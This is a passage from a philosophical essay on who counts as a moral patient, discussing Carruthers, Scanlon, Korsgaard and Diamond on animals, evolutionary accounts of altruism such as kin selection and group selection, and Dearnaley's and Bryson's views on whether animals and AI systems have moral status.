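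Kagan's proposal distinguishes the right cases, at least where the impairment has an outside cause. How it applies to genetic impairments is less clear, because some philosophers doubt that the same individual could have existed with a very different genome. It is also hard to see why an unrealised possibility should matter so much. A man who could have bought the winning lottery ticket has no claim on the prize. Moral status may not be like a prize, but the proposal still seems more to describe what many people feel about these cases than to explain why they are right to feel it.

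Carruthers argues that rational agents would have reasons of their own to give every human being full standing, without claiming that infants have anything in themselves that animals lack. One reason is that there is no sharp line between a baby and an adult, or between a person of low intelligence and a person with a severe impairment, so if the rules denied rights to some humans, unscrupulous people would keep extending the exclusion to others. Carruthers thinks most people need simple rules that they can't easily abuse, so he wouldn't make rights increase gradually with rationality, as a theorist might propose. He sees no similar danger in drawing a line between humans and other animals, because that line is sharp.

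His other argument concerns social stability. People care about their children as much as they care about anything, so they couldn't live with rules that denied children standing. Protecting children only out of respect for their parents' feelings wouldn't be enough, because the rules protect property in the same way. Suppose someone's cherished Mercedes is blocking the entrance to a mine, and a man trapped inside would have to wait five days to get out. He may wreck the car to escape, even if his life isn't in danger, and the owner should accept it. No parent would accept the destruction of their child to spare someone a five-day wait. Rational agents can foresee this, so they will give children the same basic rights as everyone else.

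Many societies have practised infanticide and remained stable. Carruthers replies that traditional or religious beliefs supported the practice, and that modern societies expect moral rules to survive open criticism. He adds that many of these communities were close to starvation and let infants die rather than killing them. Both points are fair, but they make a newborn's rights depend on the attitudes and circumstances of the adults around it.

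Carruthers denies that this makes infants second-class. Whatever leads the agents to adopt a rule, the rule gives a baby the same basic protection as an adult. He seems right, since the reason for making a rule can differ from its content. But this weakens his case against animals. If a rule made for the sake of adults can give real claims to beings who aren't rational agents, then animals are excluded only because people aren't attached to them in the right way, not because they lack rational agency. Carruthers says as much about pets, doubting that keeping them is universal among humans and noting that most people would think it wrong to keep a pet whose presence gave a child life-threatening allergic reactions. In a society that loved its dogs as it loved its children, his argument from stability would seem to give dogs full standing.

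Scanlon offers contract theorists another option, in which a trustee could consider which rules a creature would have reason to reject if it could speak for itself. He thinks this makes sense only if the creature is conscious and has a good of its own. Infants and people with severe impairments qualify, and so do animals that feel pain. A contract with trustees therefore answers the objection by covering animals.

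Carruthers objects to appointing representatives for animals behind Rawls's veil. He thinks they would demand rights equal to those of humans, and that mountains and ancient buildings would soon need representatives too. Scanlon's conditions exclude the mountains, and his trustees need not demand equality, since whether it is reasonable to reject a rule depends partly on how much the alternatives would burden others. Carruthers's main objection is that nobody would appoint a trustee for an animal without already believing that the animal deserves protection. This is a difficulty for a theory meant to derive all of morality from an agreement, but Scanlon is describing only what people owe to one another, and he allows that pain gives people reasons whether or not the sufferer can reason.

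Scanlon considers the idea of trustees for animals but doesn't commit himself to it. He also considers the possibility that torturing an animal is wrong in a broader sense, because of the pain, without wronging anyone to whom people must justify themselves. For humans with severe impairments, he argues instead that they are born to us, and that this tie is a good reason to treat them as we treat other humans. Anyone who accepts this reason is basing some moral claims on membership.

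An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on moral status concluded that no existing account gives infants and cognitively impaired humans full status without also giving it to most animals. The replies above don't clearly refute that conclusion. Carruthers's reply comes closest, but it makes an infant's standing depend on what adults can tolerate.

### Astrid's cat

Anyone who denies that animals have moral standing has to explain why it is wrong to set fire to a cat, which Carruthers agrees is very wrong. He first considers the idea that cruelty is wrong because it offends people who love animals, much as an owner who defaces a beautiful old house offends people who enjoy looking at it. On this account, cruelty would be wrong in the street but not in a private garage. There would also be no grounds for objecting to factory farms, because their owners could tell anyone who was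 upset not to think about them.

To show that the idea fails, Carruthers imagines Astrid, a rich woman who leaves the solar system for good in her own rocket, with a cat for company and no radio. Out of boredom she ties the cat to a wall and uses it as a dartboard. Nobody will ever find out, so nobody will be offended, yet what she does still seems very wrong. In the 1992 version she also has the Mona Lisa on board, and Carruthers is prepared to say that throwing darts at it instead would not be wrong. DeGrazia and Millum use a similar case, in which a man secretly beats an ownerless bird to death, and conclude that we can adequately explain why this is wrong only if the bird has moral status.

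Carruthers prefers to say that Astrid acts wrongly because of what her act shows about her. He argues that people judge other acts this way. In his example, a doctor at a medical conference sees a man collapse in a hotel bar and goes on sipping her martini. Dozens of other doctors can see him and will help, so she does no harm and the man has no claim on her in particular, but she is still callous. Similarly, Astrid is cruel. Cruelty is a bad trait because cruel people are likely to violate the rights of other human beings, so rational agents would agree to discourage it.

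On this account, a kind person helps an injured animal for the animal's sake, not to improve her own character. She sympathises with the animal's pain, but her sympathy counts as a virtue for reasons to do with people. This improves on Kant, whose kind dog-owner can seem to be practising for how he treats people. But once she learns the theory, the kind person is in a slightly strange position. She must go on responding to the animal's pain as if it mattered in itself, while believing that it matters morally only because people who ignore such pain tend to treat other people badly.

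Carruthers also thinks that the link between cruelty to animals and cruelty to humans is probably cultural. Western children learn not to be cruel partly by learning not to pull out the cat's whiskers. Where people don't keep pets or teach morality in this way, he says, someone who slowly strangles a dog because he believes it improves the meat isn't displaying cruelty. Many readers will find this harder to accept than the denial of rights to animals, since the dog suffers the same in either culture. Carruthers's view also suggests that the woman may do as she likes with the nest, so long as she doesn't enjoy the wasps' suffering, because nobody around her learned kindness by being gentle to wasps.

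### Korsgaard's reply to Kant

Christine Korsgaard, in a 2004 lecture and a 2018 book both called *Fellow Creatures*, argues that Kant's own principles imply that we have duties to animals. She agrees with Kant that only rational beings can make moral laws, but she argues that these laws also protect beings who can't make them, just as a parliament can protect children who can't vote.

Korsgaard's argument begins with the act of choosing. Someone who takes an aspirin for a headache treats the relief as worth having and expects others to treat it as mattering too. She thereby claims to be an end in herself, whose good others should take into account. But food, warmth and relief from pain are good for her because she is an animal, and they would be good for her even if she couldn't reason. Korsgaard thinks that in claiming these things matter, the person commits herself to the principle that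 if things can be good or bad for a creature, its good matters. Things can be good or bad for other animals, so she must treat them as ends too.

Kant could resist the last step by saying that the woman with the headache claims only that the good of *rational* beings matters, including the part of it that they share with animals. This reply is consistent, and Korsgaard doesn't seem to have shown that rejecting her broader principle involves a contradiction. But it requires Kant to hold that a headache deserves attention only because the person who has it can also act on principle, which is odd. Korsgaard's argument depends on much the same thought as Nagel's and is about as persuasive.

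These views differ in whether they allow duties about animals that people don't owe *to* animals:

| View | What duties about animals rest on | Owed to the animal? |
|---|---|---|
| Kant | A person's duty to preserve her own sympathy | No |
| Carl Cohen | Commitments, relationships and decency towards sentient creatures | Some are, but the animal has no rights |
| Gauthier | The bargainers' interests and affections | No |
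| Carruthers | A character that is good for people | No |
| Scanlon | The badness of pain, or what a trustee could reject | Only if animals have trustees |
| Korsgaard | The animal's own good | Yes |

### Being one of us

Scanlon's remark about the tie of birth suggests a simpler reason for including every human being, which is that they are human. Bernard Williams defends this reason in his 2006 essay "The Human Prejudice". He thinks human beings are important to human beings, and that it is a mistake to ask whether they are important from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. When someone says she pulled a stranger out of a river because he was a human being, people understand her reason without her adding that he could follow universal rules. Infants and people with severe impairments are human too, so the objection that troubles Cohen and Carruthers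 doesn't arise.

Williams imagines that fair-minded and far-sighted aliens arrive on Earth and decide, for good reasons, that it would be best to remove the human race. Some humans might accept the aliens' reasoning and help them. Williams thinks the only question left to ask these people would be "Which side are you on?"

Peter Singer replies that people usually ask this question in wars and in racial or religious conflicts, to make doubt look like treason. It replaces the question of what is right with one about loyalty. Singer thinks it fantastical that removing humanity could be the only way to prevent much greater misery and injustice, but if it were, he holds that people ought to resist the urge to stand by their own group.

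Few people would accept Singer's whole position, but the example doesn't support Williams much either. Anyone may resist being killed, and may defend her family, without believing that outsiders count for nothing. Ordinary loyalty also has limits, since a father may buy shoes for his own daughter before he buys them for a stranger's, but he may not torture the stranger's daughter for fun. Williams never claimed that animal suffering is of no concern. His argument supports the woman in putting her child's safety ahead of the wasps', but it doesn't show that she has no reason to care about their pain.

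Defenders of this view must also explain why this membership should count and not some other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes a worry about letting biological humanity suffice, which is that humans would get their status just by belonging to a species, while other animals would have to show that they have particular capacities. Some philosophers reply that they are more certain that all humans are moral equals than of any argument to the contrary. *Discoursive humanity as a transcendental basis for cognitive disability ethics and policies*, which examines the long dispute between Kittay and McMahan, concludes that the real justification on each side lies in deeply held convictions about who must belong to the community of equals. If so, Williams is at least candid about where his justification stops. But the conviction that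 all humans belong to that community does not rule out other members.

Cora Diamond uses the idea of membership to bring animals closer to human beings. In "Eating Meat and Eating People", from 1978, she complains that Singer and Regan can't explain even the most obvious facts about how people treat one another. For example, people don't eat their dead, even those who died in accidents and whose flesh would be good to eat. On her account, this is because we understand a human being as something not to be eaten, rather than because eating the dead would harm their interests. Diamond thinks people learn what a human being is partly by sitting at a table where humans eat animals. Carruthers has a similar case, in which Astrid feeds her dead companion to the cat, but he takes it to be about Astrid's character.

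Diamond, herself a vegetarian, thinks that people can also come to see an animal as a fellow creature. In her sense, a fellow creature is company of a sort, another mortal being that lives alongside people and that they can pity, as someone might pity a bird that comes to the window in winter. The term isn't a biological category. This pity is for the animal itself, so Diamond doesn't reduce it to a duty to other people, but she doesn't derive it from a right or a sum of interests either.

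Diamond's view seems truer to how many people feel about animals than a calculation of equal interests does, but it is less useful to someone who doesn't feel that way. Singer can at least tell the woman at the back door that she is being inconsistent. Diamond can offer her a poem or a closer look at the nest, but if she still sees only pests, Diamond has no further premise to prove her wrong.

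## How natural selection could have produced morality

Some people think humans have moral feelings and rules because these helped human groups survive and reproduce, and they therefore doubt that anyone owes wasps anything. Whether this would settle who is a moral patient is a philosophical question, but the explanation itself is a claim about the past, and biologists and anthropologists have tested parts of it.

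An evolutionary account of morality must first explain why organisms help each other. Natural selection spreads traits that raise an organism's fitness, meaning its expected number of offspring, and helping others often lowers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the example of vervet monkeys, which call out to warn others when they see a predator. A caller draws attention to itself, while a silent monkey benefits from the others' warnings without taking that risk. Silent monkeys should therefore leave more offspring, until no callers remain. Social wasps are a more extreme case, because their nests depend on sterile workers that spend their lives tending the queen and her larvae.

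Biologists call such behaviour altruism whatever its motive, and even if it has none. The word covers a worker wasp that feels nothing for her sisters as well as a woman who nurses her sick brother out of love. The woman can sincerely care about her brother even if evolution explains why people have such feelings.

### Darwin's tribes

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin suggested that morality spread because it helped tribes defeat their rivals. He thought that if two prehistoric tribes competed and were otherwise equal, the one with more brave, sympathetic and faithful members would conquer the other. High moral standards, he argued, give a man and his children little or no advantage over the rest of their tribe, but they give the tribe "an immense advantage" over other tribes.

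Darwin doubted that natural selection could increase the number of self-sacrificing men within a tribe. He reasoned that the bravest men die in battle more often than their comrades, so a man ready to sacrifice himself "would often leave no offspring to inherit his noble nature". He therefore looked for other causes. As people became better at reasoning, each would learn that those who give help usually receive it. Darwin called this a "low motive", but thought the habit of helping would strengthen sympathy. He believed praise and blame mattered much more. A man who risked his life for glory could inspire others to do the same, and so might do his tribe more good than by having children who took after him.

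Darwin also thought that habits practised for many generations probably become hereditary. Biologists no longer believe this, so the modern versions of both ideas rely on genes or on teaching.

### Helping relatives

In another remark, Darwin came close to the best-supported explanation of altruism. He pointed out that an inventive man who died childless would still have blood relations in his tribe, and that farmers who discover that a slaughtered animal was valuable can recover its qualities by breeding from its family.

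In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out a precise theory of this kind, which others named kin selection. Relatives share genes, so a gene that leads an animal to help its relatives will often help copies of itself. Hamilton showed that, under certain assumptions, such a gene spreads when

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and b is the number the recipient gains. Their relatedness, r, is the probability that they share a particular gene because both inherited it from the same ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. If a caller loses one offspring on average by giving an alarm call, a gene for calling will spread if the call gives her siblings more than two extra offspring between them, or her cousins more than eight.

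The evidence for kin selection is strong. In several bird species, some adults help others raise their young, and they are much more likely to help relatives. Japanese macaques mostly defend close kin. In most social insects, an unusual genetic system makes females more closely related to their sisters than to their own offspring, so a worker wasp may pass on more genes by helping her mother breed than by breeding herself. Biologists still disagree about how much this explains.

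Animals don't need to recognise their relatives for kin selection to work. A bird that feeds whatever is in its nest usually feeds its own chicks, but it will also feed a cuckoo chick that hatches there. So a disposition that evolved because it benefited relatives can also benefit others. Darwin similarly thought that people's care for the helpless was mainly "an incidental result" of an instinct of sympathy that had evolved for social life.

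### Repayment and the choice of partners

Kin selection has more trouble explaining why people help those they know to be strangers. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that helping can benefit the helper if the recipient later returns the favour. He imagined a drowning man who has a 50% chance of dying if nobody jumps in, and a rescuer who runs a 5% risk of drowning with him. If the two later swap roles, each has exchanged a 50% risk of death for two 5% risks.

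Someone who gives up c now, with a probability w of getting b back later, gains on average when wb is greater than c. This resembles Hamilton's rule, with the chance of getting help back in place of relatedness. But a man who accepts rescue and never rescues anybody does best of all, unless others stop helping him. Withholding help in this way usually requires animals to recognise one another, though Okasha (2013), in *Notes to Biological Altruism*, mentions an exception for animals that interact with only one or a few others in their whole lives. Trivers thought that the need to keep exchanges going and to guard against cheats could explain why people feel gratitude, guilt and moral indignation.

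In 2013 Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber gave more weight to people's freedom to choose whom they work with. A hunter who keeps most of the catch will soon have nobody to hunt with, while one who accepts scraps gets less than he could have with another partner. Hunters who divide the catch according to what each contributed should do better than either. If others are good at telling who is really fair, being fair is the most reliable way to seem fair. The outcome resembles Gauthier's bargain, but natural selection produces it rather than calculation.

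Partner choice seems to explain fairness well among people who can switch to other partners, but it explains less convincingly why a man would die for his tribe, which was Darwin's example.

### Two groups of a hundred

Dying for the tribe could spread if tribes with such men did well enough to make up for their losses. George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary biology in the late 1960s, found an equation that makes it possible to check. For a population divided into groups, in which offspring always inherit their parent's type, it says:

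w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + Avg[Cov(w, z)]

On the left, w̄ is the average fitness in the whole population, and Δz̄ is the change over one generation in the share of individuals with a trait such as helping. The first term on the right compares groups. W is a group's average fitness and Z is its share of helpers. Their covariance is positive if groups with a larger share of helpers leave more offspring per member. The second term compares individuals within the same group, and is negative if helpers leave fewer offspring than their groupmates.

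In a simple model, two groups have 100 people each, one with 80 helpers and the other with 20. Each person's fitness is 1 plus the share of helpers in their group, minus 0.1 if they help. Helping lowers a person's own fitness, because one more helper raises the group's share by only 0.01, a tenth of the 0.1 that the helper loses.

| | Group with 80 helpers | Group with 20 helpers | Both together |
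|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring per helper | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.58 |
| Offspring per non-helper | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.32 |
| Helpers in the next generation | 136 of 172 | 22 of 118 | 158 of 290 |
| Share of helpers, before and after | 80%, then 79.1% | 20%, then 18.6% | 50%, then 54.5% |

The share of helpers falls within both groups but rises in the whole population, because the group with more helpers grows much faster. The equation separates these two effects. The first group's average fitness is 1.72, which is 0.27 above the overall average of 1.45, and its share of helpers is 0.3 above the average. The second group is below average by the same amounts, so the covariance between groups is 0.27 × 0.3, or 0.081. Within each group, helping lowers a helper's fitness by 0.1 and the variance of the trait is 0.8 × 0.2, so the covariance is −0.1 × 0.16, or −0.016. The total is 0.065, and dividing it by the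 average fitness of 1.45 gives the rise of about 4.5 percentage points.

Altruism can keep spreading only if something keeps making the groups differ in their share of helpers. If the groups stayed separate for ever, the share of helpers would fall towards zero in both, and so in the whole population. If everyone mixed and formed two new groups with equal shares of helpers, no difference between groups would offset the helpers' disadvantage within each group, and helpers would fall from 54.5% to 52.8% in the next generation.

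### The dispute over group selection

Many mid-twentieth-century biologists, including Konrad Lorenz, assumed that natural selection works for the good of the group or species. In the 1960s George Williams and John Maynard Smith argued that selection between groups is usually too weak to matter much. Individuals reproduce faster than groups replace one another, so a selfish mutant in a group of altruists will probably spread before the group's advantage over other groups has any effect. Richard Dawkins later called this problem "subversion from within", and for decades most biologists rejected the theory of group selection.

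The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson defended it again in their 1998 book *Unto Others*. They would say that the helpers in the example above do worse than the non-helpers in their own group, and spread only because groups with more helpers do better. They warned against averaging across groups, which hides this. The average helper has 1.58 offspring and the average non-helper 1.32, so a biologist who looked only at those figures might conclude that helping benefits the helper.

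*Social semantics*, a 2007 review by West, Griffin and Gardner, quotes an earlier remark by the biologist Alan Grafen that the difference between kin selection and the newer models of group selection is "purely didactic". In their view, the group selection models describe the same process in more confusing terms.

The same two groups illustrate their point. On average, 68% of the members of a helper's group are helpers, compared with 32% for a non-helper's group. The difference, 0.36, can serve as r in Hamilton's rule, even if nobody in either group is related. In an all-helper group, help would give each member one extra offspring, so b is 1. The cost of helping, c, is 0.1. Since rb (0.36) is greater than c, Hamilton's rule also predicts that helpers will spread. Hamilton recognised in the 1970s that what matters is whether altruists tend to benefit other altruists, and that kinship is only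 the most common reason they do.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the newer form of group selection is mathematically equivalent to kin selection in most cases, if not all. That hasn't ended the argument. In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson criticised Hamilton's approach in the journal *Nature*, and more than a hundred biologists signed a reply. *Contrasting views of kin selection assessed* (2014) summarises a review by the philosophers Jonathan Birch and Samir Okasha, who think both sides are partly right but have sometimes talked past each other. They suggest choosing whichever description better fits the causes at work in a particular case, though they admit the idea needs more development.

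So biologists who reject the phrase "group selection" may still accept everything that others use it to describe. A dispute about history matters more for the origin of ethics. Selection between groups could have favoured altruism in early humans only if their groups differed enough, and for long enough, in how many altruists they had, and biologists cannot show mathematically that they did.

### Altruism and war

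Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, used a computer simulation to test whether fighting could have done what Darwin supposed. Each simulated person inherited two traits, being either altruistic or not and either parochial or tolerant. Altruists help their group at a loss to themselves. Parochial people are hostile to outsiders, while tolerant people gain from dealing with them peacefully. Only people who are both altruistic and parochial fight, because the other parochial people won't risk their lives for the group.

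There were 20 groups, each with 26 members of the same generation, and a quarter of each generation moved to a randomly chosen group. Each generation, every group met another. The more of their members were parochial, the more likely the meeting was to be hostile. A hostile meeting was more likely to become a war if one group had a much larger share of fighters. For example, if fighters made up 60% of one group and 40% of the other, there was a 20% chance of war. In a war, 14% of the fighters on both sides died, and if one group in this example was defeated, half of its survivors would also die. The winners' offspring then took the empty places.

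The population spent most of its time near one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of people were altruistic and about 15% were parochial, only 4% were both, and 24% of meetings were hostile. In the warlike state, about 85% of people were altruistic and about 85% were parochial, two thirds were fighters, and three quarters of meetings were hostile. Neither trait could spread without the other. The population sometimes moved from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations (about 5,000 years).

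Fighters survived for the same reason the helpers did in the two groups of a hundred. Evenly matched groups avoided war, so most wars were ones in which a group with many fighters beat a group with fewer, and the benefits of winning went largely to other fighters. An individual fighter would still have left more offspring by giving up fighting.

In the simulation's warlike state, war killed only 3.6% of the population in each generation, less than a third of an estimate for early humans based on archaeology and studies of foraging peoples. However, that estimate comes from an earlier paper by Bowles, and researchers disagree about how often ancient foragers fought. The simulation also let group sizes change only through conquest, so a generous group couldn't grow peacefully and send out settlers. This restriction was meant to isolate the effect of war, but it means the simulation can't show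 that altruism needed war to evolve.

Choi and Bowles say there is no evidence that genes like the ones in their model exist. They claim only that such genes, if they existed, could have spread in this way. They also say teaching can easily redirect people's hostility to outsiders, or even override it. They cite an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which people punished someone who was ungenerous to a member of their language group more severely if that person came from another group. Either the model or upbringing could explain this behaviour.

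### Customs instead of genes

Migration is a serious problem for any theory that explains the spread of altruism by genetic differences between groups. If a random quarter of each group of a hundred switched groups before anyone helped, the shares of helpers would change from 80% and 20% to 65% and 35%. The covariance between groups would fall to about 0.020 and the covariance within them would be about minus 0.023, so helpers would begin to die out.

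Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson have argued since the 1980s that culture solves this problem. Newcomers keep their genes but often adopt local customs, especially if they tend to copy the majority or if others punish those who don't conform. Neighbouring groups can then keep very different customs despite constant migration, and the customs of successful groups can replace those of others. This can happen without anyone dying, since people can also imitate a more prosperous neighbouring group or move to join it. Boyd and Richerson call this cultural group selection.

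It is a plausible answer to the problem of migration, and it would work quickly enough to matter in recorded history. But the customs that survive aren't necessarily good for groups. Punishment can maintain almost any custom, including a harmful one, and a custom can spread because it suits powerful people. Researchers agree that people learn many of their moral rules from others, but disagree about how much competition between groups shaped those rules.

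### Moral rules in 60 societies

If morality evolved to support cooperation, people everywhere should consider cooperative behaviour good. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested this with an archive of anthropologists' reports on 60 societies, selected to represent every region of the world. They searched 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources for moral judgments about seven kinds of behaviour that evolutionary theory and game theory treat as cooperative. They found 962 judgments, of which 961 were favourable.

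| Behaviour | Favourable judgments | Societies in which they appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 |
| Helping relatives | 214 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 |
| Returning favours and avenging injuries | 151 | 43 |
| Deferring to superiors | 133 | 35 |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 9 |

The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a display of dominance, although seven other passages show that they also valued respect for property.

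The near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the coding rules made favourable results easy to get. For example, a mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" counted as approval. Two of the researchers did the first round of coding. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, then checked the relevant paragraphs, and agreement was only moderate before the three discussed their differences. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religion and cooperation in 15 cultures, warns that databases coded from anthropologists' reports tend to have systematic gaps and unrepresentative samples. Even so, none of the 60 societies appears to have condemned any of the seven behaviours in general, which would be unexpected if morality varied without limit.

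The survey looked only at cooperative behaviour, so it couldn't show that morality is only about cooperation. In comments printed with the article, the psychologist Paul Bloom says that people everywhere also moralise sex and the treatment of the dead, and that even babies object to hitting. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban add that some moral rules prevent cooperation, such as a ban on selling kidneys, which stops exchanges that both sides want. Curry and colleagues reply that people condemn harm when it is uncooperative but approve of it as punishment or self-defence, and they expect that much of sexual morality involves cooperation too. They agree that this still needs testing.

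Bloom also observes that rats and dogs cooperate, presumably without any idea of right and wrong. The need to cooperate might therefore explain why humans help one another, but it can't by itself explain why they have moral ideas, such as the idea that they ought to help.

The survey also does not favour selection between groups over the alternatives. Kin selection would predict the praise for helping relatives, and reciprocity would predict the praise for returning favours. The survey counted going to war for one's group as helping it, which fits Choi and Bowles's simulation, but Curry and colleagues explain group loyalty by the advantages individuals gain from coordinating. Their results give more support to the broad claim that much of morality concerns cooperation than to the narrower claim that it exists to serve the fitness of groups.

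## Who counts if morality exists to keep groups going

Suppose the narrower claim is still true, and people have moral feelings and rules only because these helped their ancestors' groups last. The woman with the wasps' nest then has a new reason to ignore the wasps' pain. She might say that morality exists to help people live together, and that because wasps were never part of any human group, it makes no sense to ask what she owes them.

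Roger Dearnaley, who describes himself as a scientist and an engineer, develops a version of this idea in the online essay series *AI, Alignment, and Ethics* and a later essay, *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*. In *After Alignment*, Dearnaley and Herd trace it to an unpublished trilogy of novels about a future in which people had learned to control AI and had to decide what goals to give it. Dearnaley still writes mainly about that decision, but his answer depends on a general account of what morality is and whom it covers.

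### The compact and its parties

In *2.5. Evolution and Ethics*, Dearnaley argues that goals arrived with living things. Chemists can describe molecules without mentioning goals, but psychologists can hardly describe people without them. He attributes this to natural selection, which favours organisms that behave as if they want food, safety and offspring. These wants clash in a social species, where one animal may want to steal what another wants to keep. He thinks humans, who evolved in tribes of around 50 to 100, therefore acquired a sense of fairness and a readiness to turn on anyone who violates it. This produced a simple social contract that nobody had to invent, in which each member respects the evolutionary fitness of the others and their families, provided that they respect hers and her fitness doesn't directly conflict with theirs.

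It takes several premises to get from this history to a limit on moral patienthood:

1. Human moral instincts evolved because they helped the members of a group to cooperate.
2. These instincts sustain a compact, in which each member respects the others' fitness in return for the same respect.
3. A being can be a party to the compact only if it has a fitness of its own and either belongs to the group or lives with it as a partner, as dogs do.
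4. To be a moral patient is to be a party to the compact.
5. So a being that has no fitness, or that lives outside the group, is not a moral patient, whatever it feels.

Dearnaley deliberately leaves consciousness out of the premises. He says in a footnote to *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* that natural selection depends on how others respond to one's actions, so it would favour the same alliances even if one's allies were zombies with no experience. He suspects that the concept of consciousness began as a rule of thumb for recognising intelligent agents, and that philosophers then made it a subject of its own.

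A wasp has evolutionary fitness, since even a sterile worker passes on her genes by helping her mother breed. But wasps fail the test of membership, as leopards do. Dearnaley thinks anyone who tried to be fair to a leopard would be misapplying an instinct that evolved for dealing with people.

The fitness requirement also causes trouble in human cases. Nothing anyone does to an eighty-year-old widower with no children or living relatives can affect how many copies of his genes reach the next generation, so he has less fitness to respect than a worker wasp has. Yet nobody doubts that others can wrong him. Dearnaley could answer that the compact covers kinds of being, whatever each member's prospects, perhaps because a group that abandoned its old people would frighten everyone who expected to grow old. That is plausible, but it means that the widower's protection comes from other people's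 interest in a simple rule rather than from his own fitness.

The evidence on cooperation supports the first premise fairly well. The second is more speculative, since people in every society seem to protect one another from pain and humiliation as well as from threats to their offspring. But the fourth premise matters most, and it isn't a claim about biology. Someone could accept the whole history of the compact and still think the wasp's pain matters, just as someone could accept that people first made laws to protect property and still think laws should protect the poor.

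### Moral weight on loan

Most people care about some animals, and any theory that excludes animals has to explain this. Dearnaley argues that humans lend animals moral weight. Nearly everyone finds animal suffering unpleasant to witness or think about, so a society that wants to spare its members distress will restrain cruelty to animals, but for the sake of the people it upsets.

Dearnaley thinks animals' moral weight is borrowed from humans who care about them, and that this explains some odd patterns in how people treat animals. Large, fluffy animals with big eyes get more weight than fish, and fish get more than insects, because they trigger human parental instincts to different degrees. Animals also get more weight when people can see their suffering. Many countries prosecute people who stage public cockfights but allow slaughterhouses to kill chickens by the million. This is hard to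 explain as a policy for the good of chickens, and Dearnaley says it was never meant as one. On his account, a farm animal loses its borrowed weight when it enters the killing area, as long as nobody inflicts significant unnecessary cruelty there.

The idea that animals borrow their moral importance from people describes many laws well. As an account of why cruelty is wrong, it has the same weakness as the idea that cruelty offends animal lovers, which Carruthers considered and rejected. Neither explains why it would be wrong for Astrid, alone in her rocket with a cat, to throw darts at it, since she grants the cat no importance and nobody else will ever know. The idea also doesn't match how people think when they help animals. A man who climbs into a canal to save a drowning dog thinks the dog's trouble is a reason to help, not that he is lending it some of his own importance. If he is right,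 the dog's importance was never borrowed. Otherwise, people lend importance to animals by mistake, and it isn't clear why a society that understood the mistake should keep making it.

Dearnaley's reasons for giving animals only borrowed moral weight are mostly practical. In the overview of *AI, Alignment, and Ethics*, he says that extending full consideration to all sentient animals is incredibly hard, "so, sadly, for now" people need a more pragmatic approach. Much of the difficulty comes from the enormous number of ants. He allows that a far more advanced civilisation might manage it one day. But if being a moral patient meant being a party to the compact, technology could make an outsider a patient only by bringing it into the group. His regret makes more sense if he thinks, at least some of the time, that the animals' suffering gives people a reason to include them, but one they can't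 yet act on.

Dearnaley thinks that humans have a strong motive to include any species as intelligent as themselves. Such a species would sooner or later object to being excluded, possibly with weapons of mass destruction, whereas no animal ever will. He admits that this argument sounds somewhat like "might makes right". Bentham explained the law's neglect of animals in much the same way, but he was describing how an injustice arose.

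### Machines, and ethics as what holds a society together

Dearnaley uses the argument mainly to deny moral status to AI. Because people build AI systems, he classes them with a beaver's dam, which selection shapes for the beaver's benefit and which has no fitness of its own. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* he calls it a category error to give such a thing moral weight, and adds that a system with properly designed goals would decline moral weight if offered it. He would include a human mind copied onto a computer, and robots that had really evolved, so being made of silicon does not rule a mind out. Some readers answered that ancestry is irrelevant, because any mind able to compete with people could propose the same bargain, that each side treat the other as a moral patient or else the two are at war. Dearnaley replies that humans would be in a losing position if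 they bargained with something much cleverer than themselves, and so should not build such a mind if it would want moral status. But he is cautiously in favour of granting moral status to systems of roughly human ability that behave like people, if nobody can make them safer. This concedes most of the readers' point, because inclusion then depends on who can usefully strike a bargain, as in Gauthier's theory, rather than on who evolved.

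In "Patiency Is Not a Virtue" (2018), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson reaches a similar conclusion about machines without appealing to category errors. She assumes that ethics is the set of behaviour that maintains a society. Societies keep rebuilding their ethical systems, just as they keep redesigning their machines, so in her view people have to decide whether a machine is a moral patient rather than discover it. She thinks people could build machines that were moral patients, but that doing so would be undesirable, so they are obliged not to build machines to which they would have obligations.

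The difference matters for animals. On Dearnaley's stricter statements, someone who treats an outsider as a moral patient has misunderstood what sort of thing the outsider is. On an account like Bryson's, she has made a proposal, and others can judge it by what it would do to their society. A rule that people should kill wasps quickly would probably have no effect on any society. So the assumption that ethics maintains societies doesn't exclude the wasps, but it doesn't give the woman at the back door any reason to include them either. Bryson's argument also needs a further premise, that the society ought to be kept going as it is. Slaveholding societies had rules that maintained them too, so people who know which arrangements would keep their society going might still ask whether it ought to continue unchanged.

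### An explanation of why people care

"Morality exists to keep groups going" can be an explanation of why people came to care about one another, a definition of the word "moral", or an instruction to do whatever makes one's group fittest. The argument about the compact is appealing partly because it shifts between these meanings, and it looks weaker when it sticks to one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* distinguishes an empirical sense of "morality", which refers to judgments, feelings and behaviour that scientists can observe and try to explain, from a normative sense, which refers to how people ought to live. An anthropologist might report that a village's code lets boys pull the wings off insects, but a villager who knows the code can still wonder whether the boys should do it. According to the entry, there are no simple or straightforward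 moves from the scientific project to conclusions about how people ought to live.

Dearnaley says he is offering only an explanation and some prudential advice. He isn't a moral realist, meaning he doesn't believe in moral truths that hold independently of what people value. A reader of *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* wrote that a sentient being's suffering matters "full stop", and accused him of making moral claims while denying it. Dearnaley replied that "if you do this, everyone will die" is a factual statement, and that he leaves it to his readers to add that everyone's death would be bad.

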